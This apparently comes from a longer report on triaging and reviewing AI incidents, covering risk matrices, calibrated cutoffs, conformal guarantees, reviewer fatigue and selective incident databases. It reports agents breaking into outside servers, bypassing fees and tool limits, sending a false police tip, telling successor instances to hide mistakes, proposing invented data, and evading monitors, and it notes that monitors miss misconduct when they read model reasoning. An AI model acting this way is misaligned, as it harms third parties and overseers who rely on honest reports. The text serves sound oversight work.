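Human grades are not a reliable reference either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI safety in mental-health conversations. For severity of potential harm, the intraclass correlation was 0.186, which means less than a fifth of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between the cases. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes cases.

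### Multiplying grades

Many organisations combine severity with likelihood in a risk matrix, a table with grades of likelihood along one side and grades of severity along the other. Some multiply the two grades to get a score. Here is an invented scale:

| Grade | Likelihood | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1% | Below $1,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | $10,000 to $100,000 |
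| 4 | 10% to 50% | $100,000 to $10 million |
| 5 | Above 50% | Above $10 million |

Suppose a chatbot has a 60% chance of paying out $2,000 in wrong refunds. This risk has a score of 5 × 2 = 10 and an expected loss of $1,200. Suppose also that an AI agent has a 0.5% chance of wiping a customer database, which would cost $5 million. That risk has a score of 2 × 4 = 8 and an expected loss of $25,000. The matrix ranks the refunds higher, although the expected loss from wiping the database is about 20 times as large.

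The mistake comes from treating the grades as quantities. They are ordinal, so they give an order but no distances, and a severity of 4 is not twice a severity of 2. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, cites a risk matrix in guidance from the UK's aviation regulator. The numbers in the matrix imply that a "remote" chance of a "hazardous" event is exactly twice as risky as an "improbable" chance of a "major" one.

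*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that these problems are general. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It also gives the same rating to very different risks, which Cox calls range compression. In the table above, a 12% chance of losing $150,000 and a 45% chance of losing $9 million both score 16, although their expected losses are $18,000 and about $4 million.

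Cox also found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequent events tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose a matrix measures likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and counts values above 0.5 as high. It rates a case "medium" if one of the two is high and "low" if neither is. A case with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.05 is medium, and the product of the two is 0.035. A case with likelihood 0.1 and severity 0.65 is also medium, and its product is 0.065. A case with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low, but its product is 0.14, the largest of the three. A reviewer who chose cases at random would do better than one who followed the matrix. AI incidents plausibly have this pattern, since bad answers are common and disasters are rare.

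One way to avoid the problem is to ask for probabilities from the start. MIT FutureTech had experts divide 100 points among five severity levels for each type of risk, according to how likely they thought each level was. *AI Harmonics* (2025) instead keeps the grades without turning them into numbers, and ranks categories of harm by how concentrated the most severe harms are in each. This ranking helps a regulator decide which kinds of harm to work on, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular case is real, which is needed to set a cost-based cutoff.

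### Calibration

A classifier usually gives each case a score between 0 and 1. The scores are calibrated if about 30% of the cases that score 0.3 are real incidents, and likewise for every other value. Calibration is separate from ranking. Halving a set of calibrated scores keeps the cases in the same order, but the scores no longer match the real frequencies.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured calibration in language models that judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 72% of comparisons in one dataset, but its confidence was off by 22 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too high. The much smaller Mistral-7B agreed on 62%, and its confidence was off by 37 points. Jung and colleagues reduced these average errors to about 10 and 8 points by having each model imitate several human annotators and using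 the level of agreement among the imitated annotators as its confidence.

A score can also lose its calibration when incidents are rarer in use than they were in training. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Suppose that it is well calibrated on such a mixture and gives a case 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one case in 10,000 is a real incident in practice, the odds shrink by a factor of 9,999:

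9 × 1/9,999 ≈ 0.0009.

The real probability is about 0.09%. This correction assumes that incidents and harmless cases each look the same in practice as they did in training.

### The cost of a review and the cost of a miss

Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a case is a real incident, *B* the loss that a review would avert if it is, and *c* the cost of the review. On average, a review averts a loss of *pB*, so it is worth doing when *pB* > *c*. The cutoff is therefore

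*p** = *c*/*B*.

If a review costs $50 and would avert a loss of $100,000, the cutoff is a probability of 0.05%. At that probability, one case in 2,000 is a real incident, and the $100,000 saved by catching it equals the cost of the 2,000 reviews. The case with a raw score of 0.9 and a real probability of 0.09% is above the cutoff, so it is worth reviewing. For that classifier, the cutoff corresponds to a raw score of about 0.83.

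*B* is the loss that review would prevent, which may be much less than the whole loss. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) expresses the expected loss as the product of the chance that a system fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm, and the average severity of the harm. Review after a failure reduces only the second factor, so *B* is that reduction multiplied by the severity.

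Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. They put the firm's maximum exposure at $500 million and assume that kill switches and human approval would have cut the chance of harm from 0.9 to about 0.15. This makes *B* $375 million. If no one had reviewed the case until the next morning, *B* would have been zero. Slow review therefore calls for a higher cutoff, though making review faster would be better.

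### Rare incidents and limited staff

Suppose that a company has 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 are real incidents, and is considering two cutoffs for the same score.

| | Loose cutoff | Strict cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real incidents sent to review | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless cases sent to review | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Total reviews | 10,089 | about 1,060 |
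| Precision | 0.9% | 5.7% |

If the staff can handle 2,000 reviews, only the strict cutoff is feasible, and the company misses 30 more incidents.

Moving from the strict cutoff to the loose one would add 9,029 reviews, which would cost about $450,000 at $50 each. They would find 30 more incidents and avert $3 million in losses if *B* is $100,000, so the company should hire more reviewers. It should not review all million cases, because that would cost $50 million and finding all 100 incidents would avert only $10 million in losses. Before scoring, the average case has a 0.01% chance of being real, which is below the 0.05% cutoff.

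Until it has hired them, the company could at least use its spare capacity. The strict cutoff leaves room for about 940 more reviews, so it could simply review the 2,000 cases with the highest scores. (These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every real incident they see, which the next section questions.)

### Combining rules with two cutoffs

For events that are both very rare and very serious, there are too few past cases to calibrate a score. A rule should therefore name such events and send them to review regardless of their score, as in the gas-leak example, and the score can be used to sort the rest.

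The score can have two cutoffs. Cases above the upper one go straight to a person, and those below the lower one are closed. Uncertain cases between the two get another automated check, usually a slower and more expensive one.

The company could use its strict cutoff as the upper one and its loose cutoff as the lower. About 1,060 cases would go directly to reviewers, and 9,029 would fall between the two cutoffs, including 30 real incidents. Suppose a stronger model checks the cases in between and passes on 20 of the 30 incidents and 5% of the harmless cases, or about 450. Reviewers would then see about 1,530 cases, which is within their capacity, and find 80 incidents instead of 60. The gain will be smaller if both models tend to overlook the same incidents.

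Two cutoffs can also interfere with each other, as *Conformal Thinking* (2026) shows for models that stop reasoning early. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that updates its score during a conversation. Suppose a developer sets the upper cutoff so that 5 of every 100 alarms are false, then adds a lower cutoff that closes conversations early if they look harmless. If the lower cutoff closes half of the conversations that would have raised true alarms but only 10% of those that would have raised false ones, 47.5 true and 4.5 false alarms remain. The false share rises from 5% to 8.7%, even though the upper cutoff is unchanged. Developers should therefore test the two cutoffs together.

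### Cutoffs with a guaranteed error rate

An organisation that can't agree on *B* can choose an error rate it is willing to accept. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this for a monitor that raises an alarm as soon as a safety score falls below a cutoff. They run the monitor on labelled past conversations and choose the most sensitive cutoff that keeps false alarms within the limit. If *k* of *n* safe conversations set off the alarm and the limit is *ε*, the condition is

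(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*.

With 999 safe conversations and a limit of 5%, the developer can accept up to 49 false alarms, because (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 5%. The added ones account for the next, unseen conversation. The guarantee holds on average over the calibration samples the developer might have drawn.

Rarity also makes the same condition hard to meet for missed incidents. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, the developer needs at least 19 labelled real incidents, and the monitor must catch all of them.

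A limit on false alarms also doesn't guarantee high recall. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, the false-alarm rate stayed within its limit on both sets of harmful conversations. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one set, using a detector trained for the task, but fewer than 80% in the other, using the general-purpose detector Llama Guard.

Jung and colleagues apply the idea to automated judges that escalate uncertain cases. A cheap model judges a comparison first, and its verdict stands if its confidence is above a cutoff. Otherwise the comparison goes to a stronger model, and if the strongest is also unsure, the system gives no verdict. The method guarantees that people will disagree with at most a chosen share of the accepted verdicts. A natural extension would be to send the cases without a verdict to a person.

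To set the cutoff, they take about 500 comparisons that people have already judged. They start with a very strict cutoff, count how often people disagree with the accepted verdicts, and calculate an upper confidence limit for the true rate of disagreement. They then loosen the cutoff step by step as long as this limit stays below the target. Suppose the target is 10% at 90% confidence, and a cutoff accepts 200 of the comparisons. It passes with 14 disagreements but fails with 15, a rate of only 7.5%, because the upper limit for the true rate is then above 10%.

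In one experiment on chatbot answers, the target was 85% agreement with people. GPT-4 on its own agreed with them only 78% of the time. The system met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, as the 90% confidence level requires. When Jung and colleagues chose a cutoff from the observed disagreement rate without the confidence limit, they met the target in fewer than 60% of the splits.

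In exchange, the system gave no verdict on 37% of the comparisons. At that rate, people would have to read 370,000 of every million incident reports. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) accepts more verdicts by using a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over calibration samples instead of for 90% of them. Its rule would allow 19 disagreements among the 200 accepted verdicts.

When mistakes are dangerous, avoiding them can mean missing many more correct decisions. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) tested software that uses surgical video to confirm that the surgeon can safely proceed. On 39 videos that experts disagreed about, a standard rule gave 8 false confirmations and a rule with a certified error limit gave 2. But the certified rule gave a timely confirmation in only 4 of the 62 cases that called for one.

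### When the guarantee fails

These guarantees assume that new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption, using answers from chatbots that were not in the calibration set, and still met their targets more than 90% of the time. The guarantees are harder to meet when an attacker learns what the judge overlooks, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) cites evaluations in which automated judges departed from human judgement under such pressure. It recommends measuring a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates on a fresh set of labelled cases. An organisation would have to repeat this measurement as its cases change.

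The method also assumes monotonicity, meaning that people disagree less with a judge's more confident verdicts. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that GPT-4's agreement with people did not always rise with its confidence. They trained a separate model to estimate confidence, and it met the agreement targets more often.

The assumption gets weaker as the number of options grows. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had judges choose the best of several answers and measured how often a stricter confidence cutoff went with lower agreement, on a scale where 0 is perfect order and 0.5 is random. For one large model judging summaries, this rose from 0.14 with five options to 0.34 with 20. A model that assigns an incident to one of 13 kinds of harm may have the same difficulty.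 To address this, Li and colleagues have the judge make a shortlist and then choose from it. If each step is 90% reliable, the guarantee for the final choice is 81%.

A more basic problem for incident review is that Jung and colleagues guarantee agreement with people, which a useless judge can achieve when incidents are rare. Among the million cases above, a judge that calls everything harmless would be right 99.99% of the time and would miss all 100 incidents. A developer therefore needs a separate limit on missed incidents, which requires labelled real incidents, and these are scarce. Biased records make this harder, as a later section explains. The low agreement among the mental-health experts is also a problem for any guarantee of agreement, because a judge can't reliably agree with people who disagree with each other.

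### Harm too large to price

For a catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, nobody has the data to estimate *B*. Data are limited even for the well-documented Knight Capital loss. Srivastava and Sah work backwards from it to a 98% chance that the software release would fail, but one failure in one release is compatible with any chance above about 3%. Critics can fairly object that a formula with such inputs gives false precision.

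The usual reply is that an organisation can't avoid putting a value on *B*, because any cutoff implies one. Rearranging the formula gives *B* = *c*/*p**. If a company pays $50 per review and only reviews cases with at least a 1% chance of being real, it is acting as though catching an incident saves $5,000. The company with the strict cutoff declined 9,029 reviews that would have found 30 incidents. If it could have staffed those reviews at $50 each, it was treating catching an incident as worth less than about $15,000. Laws imply such values too. California's threshold for catastrophic risk, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, implies about $20 million per casualty, whether or not legislators had that figure in mind.

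This reply helps expose a cutoff that its owners would be embarrassed to defend, but it doesn't establish what *B* should be. It also doesn't solve the problem of very small probabilities. If *B* is $1 billion and a review costs $50, the cutoff is one in 20 million. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 60 million similar cases without an incident to show that the risk was below that level. No developer can check a score's calibration that finely for every kind of case. For catastrophic harm, it is more practical to list the warning signs in advance, such as a model copying its own weights, and have a person review every case that shows one. The reviewer can still use the score to decide which cases to open first.

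## Screening and human review inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have far more records than their staff could read, so models do most of the reading and people see what the models pass on. People can therefore review every case that shows a warning sign only if software picks out those cases first.

### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic began its first search on 23 July 2026, looking for signs that Claude had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, identified three break-ins the next day and notified the victims on 27 July (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The break-ins occurred in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

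Anthropic had relied on an "agentic search", in which a model looks through the records on its own, so that it could disclose quickly. The search did not cover the set of records containing the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Because that transcript was not assessed, a lower cutoff would not have helped.

The second search was therefore much broader. Its 481 million transcripts came from the team that tests models for dangerous abilities, many evaluations outside cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that a model starts for part of a task. Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. This filter is sensible for finding break-ins, since a model can hardly attack a stranger's server without an address appearing in the log. It would not catch a model that quietly damaged Anthropic's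 own code without going online.

The detailed analysis came last. The four incidents comprise seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model. Anthropic mainly read the actions and written reasoning in the transcripts of these runs. It also reran the models from chosen points with altered evidence to see whether they would behave differently. It has analyzed only three of the incidents in depth because it found the fourth much later.

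An outsider judging the search as a whole would want to know how many transcripts Claude passed on to people, and how many of the transcripts it cleared were then checked by a person. METR may be able to find out, because its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets the company's employees share confidential information with it.

### Why milder cases surfaced later

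The September search found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of less severe behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee requirement that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool.

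The two reports are compatible, because a search for break-ins can correctly ignore a form containing false information. The false murder tip shows why such forms are harder to find than break-ins. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Internet access was part of the job, so the only sign of trouble in the transcript was the content of one form, not the presence of a web address.

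Another case came from ordinary work inside the company, so a search of evaluation transcripts would not turn it up. A researcher was using Claude Mythos 5, which found that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token and used one to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to cover most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

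Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. A sample is a good way to estimate how often a common behaviour occurs and a poor way to find a rare one. If a company reviews 10% of its transcripts, it has a 10% chance of including any particular run. Even with seven bad runs among them, the chance that at least one is in the sample is

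1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%.

Anthropic has since made some of this review unnecessary. It no longer runs some of the public evaluations and has moved others offline or rebuilt them so their tasks do not reach live websites, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

### Reviewers who believe the model

Anthropic's staff misread the break-ins at first. In July the company called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

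Anthropic's automated monitor made a similar mistake with Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and gave the monitor just the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

Removing the reasoning does not work in every case, though. In the break-in by an internal research model, the monitor flagged none of the actions or results. It would probably have missed the incident if the model had not eventually written about the harm. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and send the case to a person if either run flags it, but this would produce more alerts. Human reviewers could similarly look at what the model did before reading its explanation.

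### OpenAI's alerts from its own agents

OpenAI uses alerts in two ways. It tracks how often they occur, and it gives serious cases a priority grade.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company counts "misalignment flags" from one step to the next during training, and uses the counts in investigations and in decisions on whether to continue or modify the training. In one example, some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol told their successors to hide mistakes, using the summaries that agents write during long tasks so that a later instance can carry on. One agent that could not find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian news report, says that OpenAI detected this kind of behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored in Sol's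 training, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. Sol's rate, about one summary in 47, is too high for people to investigate each case, but they can still decide how to respond to the rate.

In one incident, several agents working together on a spreadsheet could not open each other's files, so they uploaded the workbook to a public file-sharing service. OpenAI's expanded monitoring treats this type of incident as P0, the top grade for a single case. The cause was only a badly configured file system, but the grade makes sense because a file had left the company's control. OpenAI repaired the system and later switched off live internet access during training.

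Escalation can also lead a company to withdraw a model. In July OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn an unreleased model after several incidents, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. In one incident, the model found a way onto the internet and publicly posted test results that OpenAI had told it to keep private.

The spreadsheet case is one of six that OpenAI published together, along with a new procedure for investigating and reporting incidents. The procedure lets the company publish an incident before it has established the cause or decided on a remedy. Of the other five cases, one from May went undiscovered for ten days and one from July for 22 days. OpenAI warns that the six cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

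Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI has also tested its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable the monitors. Because the testers know which cases are incidents, they can calculate the monitors' recall. But that figure covers only the kinds of incident that someone has already found or thought of.

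### The Tumbler Ridge account

AI companies also screen their customers' conversations and must sometimes decide whether to call the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Human investigators reviewed it, and the company banned the user. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI decided against it. Its standard for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had not identified credible or imminent planning.

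On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

The case had triggered human review, and people had read the conversations about eight months in advance. It did not meet the next threshold, for telling an outside authority. Later that month, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made this threshold more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help the company assess difficult cases, and it promised the Canadian police a direct point of contact. OpenAI said that it would have referred the account under the new rules. That is plausible, but the company made this judgement knowing what the user had gone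 on to do.

OpenAI also discovered that the shooter had opened a second account. A ban stops someone from using one account, but the company can then no longer see what that person does unless its software recognises them when they return. If the company is worried about violence and bans someone without making a referral, nobody may be monitoring that person.

OpenAI defended the stricter standard by arguing that referring too many people to police could distress young users and their families and intrude on their privacy. A looser standard could also send police a large number of reports. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, for all kinds of violations. If one ban in a thousand involved talk of violence and the company reported every one, police forces would receive about 63 reports a day from Anthropic alone. Most would concern people who were never going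 to hurt anyone, and officers would have to work out which reports mattered from a few pages of chat.

A single tragedy is not enough evidence to set the threshold, because it does not show how many similar accounts belonged to harmless people. Companies do collect evidence of mistaken bans through appeals. Users appealed against 398,000 of Anthropic's bans in those six months, and the company reversed 42,000 of them, or about 11%. Decisions not to call the police produce no such evidence, because the people they put at risk do not know about them and cannot appeal.

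### Occurrence, detection and notification

A company can be slow to find an incident, slow to tell the people affected, or both. Four cases from 2026 have exact or approximate dates for each step. In one, OpenAI's agents reached a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The company found out in August and gave notice on 10 September. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, challenged OpenAI to explain why its agents had breached government sites.

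| Incident | Occurred | Company found it | Affected party notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins by Claude models | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though one victim was hard to reach |
| Fourth break-in by a Claude model | January | August | By 9 September |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |

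Detection took longer than notification in all four cases. Even if OpenAI found the Medicare case on 1 August, detection took 44 days and notification took another 40. If it found the case on 31 August, detection took 74 days and notification took another 10.

Notification was slower than necessary in some of these cases. Anthropic told the victims of the first break-ins within three days, but took nine to tell the Philadelphia police about a tip that a model had sent through a web form. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes a White House statement that Anthropic had discovered various incidents in late September, so Anthropic may have wanted to understand them all before contacting anyone. But a police department can discard a tip without knowing why a model sent it. A company could send the victim a short notice on the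 first day and the explanation later, much as the EU allows providers to file an incomplete report first.

### Queues near full capacity

The advice in the previous section was that a company able to review 2,000 cases should use all of that capacity on the highest-scoring ones. This works for a backlog that can wait, but it works badly for urgent cases because queues grow sharply as reviewers approach full capacity.

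Suppose that one reviewer needs ten minutes for a case on average. Let *ρ* be the share of her working time that incoming cases take up. In the simplest model from queueing theory, where cases arrive at random and the time each one takes varies widely, the average wait before she opens a case is

*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × 10 minutes.

Cases wait 10 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy half the time, 90 minutes if she is busy 90% of the time, and just over three hours at 95%. At 99%, the average wait is 16.5 hours, or about two working days, even though she receives only about 4% more cases than at 95%. If cases arrive faster than she can read them, the queue grows without limit.

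Engineers first worked out this result for telephone exchanges, and real AI alerts probably don't fit the model's assumptions neatly. They tend to come in bursts, since one badly configured test can set off hundreds at once. Having several reviewers share a queue would shorten the waits, but they would still rise sharply near full capacity. A company can let urgent cases jump the queue if it also sets a maximum wait for the rest. Otherwise, with a steady supply of urgent cases, reviewers will never read some of the others.

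Anthropic had a similar backlog with its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Its software flagged those that a model could cheat in or that had been set up wrongly, but a person had to decide each case, and problems began to accumulate faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. The freeze was an effective but disruptive way to deal with the backlog, and a company can't pause its customers' conversations in the same way.

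### Alert fatigue and deference

In some cases, Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags on training environments as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. More reviewers would not have solved this problem. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more precise.

One possible explanation is alert fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to warnings as they become more frequent. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that the likelihood of doctors and nurses accepting a software reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. The study does not show how many of the ignored reminders mattered, and an AI company may likewise not know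 how many of the alerts its reviewers dismiss are important. When real alerts are rare, a reviewer who dismisses everything is nearly always right, so she cannot tell that she has become careless unless someone checks her decisions.

If a trigger fires too often, a company may leave it off, and then no reviewer sees what it would have flagged. Anthropic understandably does not run its hacking classifiers during cybersecurity evaluations, because the model is supposed to hack in these exercises and the classifiers flag so much. When Anthropic later ran them on the actions in the three main break-ins, they flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. Any one of those flags would have been enough to end the session.

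Reviewers can also trust an automated verdict too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%.

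Judging medical images is a different task from deciding whether an AI agent misbehaved, but the suggestion was presented in a similar way to a transcript shown to a reviewer under the heading "likely harmless: simulated environment". A company could hide the model's verdict until the reviewer has recorded her own. This takes more time per case, so it makes the most sense for serious cases, where a wrong answer does more harm than a slow one.

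Deference to the software can make reviewers too quick to accept its flags, while alert fatigue can make them too quick to dismiss them. Anthropic's reviewers mistakenly dismissed flags about its training environments, but excessive deference might become more common at a company with fewer and better alerts.

### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they are not tired or misled. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

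Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, suspected that many of these errors were slips of the finger by people who were used to pressing "no". When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) then repeated the experiment with more realistic luggage images, in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, and found that the effect persisted even when people could correct their answers.

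Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known cancers into radiologists' normal work, where fewer than 1% of cases are positive. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a set where half showed cancer.

All of these studies come from outside AI and involve people searching pictures, which takes seconds or minutes. Someone reading a transcript has longer to reconsider and so may miss less, although boredom over a long document may have the opposite effect. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to how many incidents a reviewer would miss.

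They are still enough to change the calculation in the previous section, which assumed that reviewers recognise every real incident. With the loose cutoff, reviewers received 90 real incidents among 10,089 cases, or just under 1%. With the strict one, they received 60 among about 1,060, or 5.7%. If reviewers miss 30% of the incidents under the loose cutoff, as Wolfe's volunteers did when targets were similarly rare, they find 63. If they miss about 20% under the strict cutoff, a value between the results for 1% and 10%, they find 48. The loose cutoff then leads them to find 15 more incidents, instead of 30 more. At $100,000 each, those 15 are worth $1.5 million, which still exceeds the $450,000 cost of the extra reviews, but the net benefit falls from $2.55 million to $1.05 million.

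Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searching in which targets were frequent and they received feedback. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags. An AI company could add transcripts of past incidents to its review queue and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed. It would have to label these transcripts in a way reviewers couldn't see, so that nobody reported an old incident to the police as a new one.

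Planted cases would also let the company measure what share of incidents its reviewers miss, though accumulating enough cases for a precise estimate would take time. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted incidents, her measured recall is 70%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%.

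## Why incident reports are incomplete and selective

An incident may never become public, even after a company's reviewers confirm it. Outsiders who count AI incidents rely mostly on databases of news stories, which capture only a fraction of the harm.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to reach a public database. Nobody can list the cases that never became known, so most of the examples here are cases that were nearly missed or that became known by another route.

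1. Detection: someone has to notice the harm. Anthropic overlooked three break-ins by Claude models for months. According to Fortune (2026), they became possible when a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet.
2. Attribution: someone has to recognise that AI was involved. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched his photo. He found out about the software because a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong.
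3. Recording: a record has to exist and survive. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents were already leaving each other messages in an internal software store. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July while fixing a security flaw, which erased the messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).
4. Disclosure: the record has to reach someone who reports it. The public learned from Reuters, not from OpenAI, that the company's agents had taken over the German wiki, as Mission Local notes.
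5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, give the example of a user posting that Claude Opus had lied to Gemini, which was refusing to transcribe a video. Journalists rarely write about posts like this, so a database built on news will probably miss them.
6. Scope: the report has to fit the database's definition. The malicious code that a maintainer refused in the UK AI Security Institute's test harmed nobody, so the OECD's monitor would class the case as a hazard and leave it out of a count of incidents.

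Moderate differences in how often incidents pass each filter can produce a very lopsided record, because the losses multiply. As an invented example, suppose that a shocking chatbot answer has a 95% chance of passing each of the six filters. It then has a 74% chance (0.95^6) of reaching the database. Suppose that a credit-scoring model penalises people from certain postcodes in ways that are hard to notice, and that each filter lets through half of such cases. Only 1.6% (0.5^6) of them reach the database. If the two kinds of incident were equally common, the database would contain about 47 chatbot cases for every credit-scoring case.

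Some of this loss happens without anyone deciding to hide anything. OpenAI erased the agents' messages as a side effect of a repair. Evidence can also be lost through delay. According to the TechRadar opinion piece on the federal practices, companies typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days, but Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Those companies may have deleted their logs by then.

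Omission is deliberate when someone knows about an incident and chooses to leave out all or part of it, much as a developer might publish only its best test result. Deliberate omission can be hard to tell apart from passive loss from outside the company. If a company's lawyers shorten the time it keeps logs because they fear lawsuits, later gaps in the record will look accidental. Better logging and clearer forms reduce passive loss, but they do little to make an unwilling company report.

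### What the main sources favour

In mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Much of the difference comes from how they collect cases. People submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most of these contributors read about an incident and pass the article on, so the database partly reflects what they happen to read.

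The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort articles from a news service. It processes them in a rolling four-day window, so it may count articles about the same event as separate events if they were published further apart. The monitor could therefore count one death twice, when it happens and again when the family sues, while missing thousands of less newsworthy harms.

Both databases favour incidents that are sudden, dramatic and new, with an identifiable victim who speaks English and has the means to attract attention. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the databases also over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries.

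Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for cases that journalists overlook. They collected 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations and agent sessions that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and identified 698 incidents in which a model had apparently pursued a goal its user did not want, hidden what it was doing, or both. Many incidents can therefore be found outside the news. But this sample is also selective, because many X users work with AI, and users can't post about deception they failed to notice.

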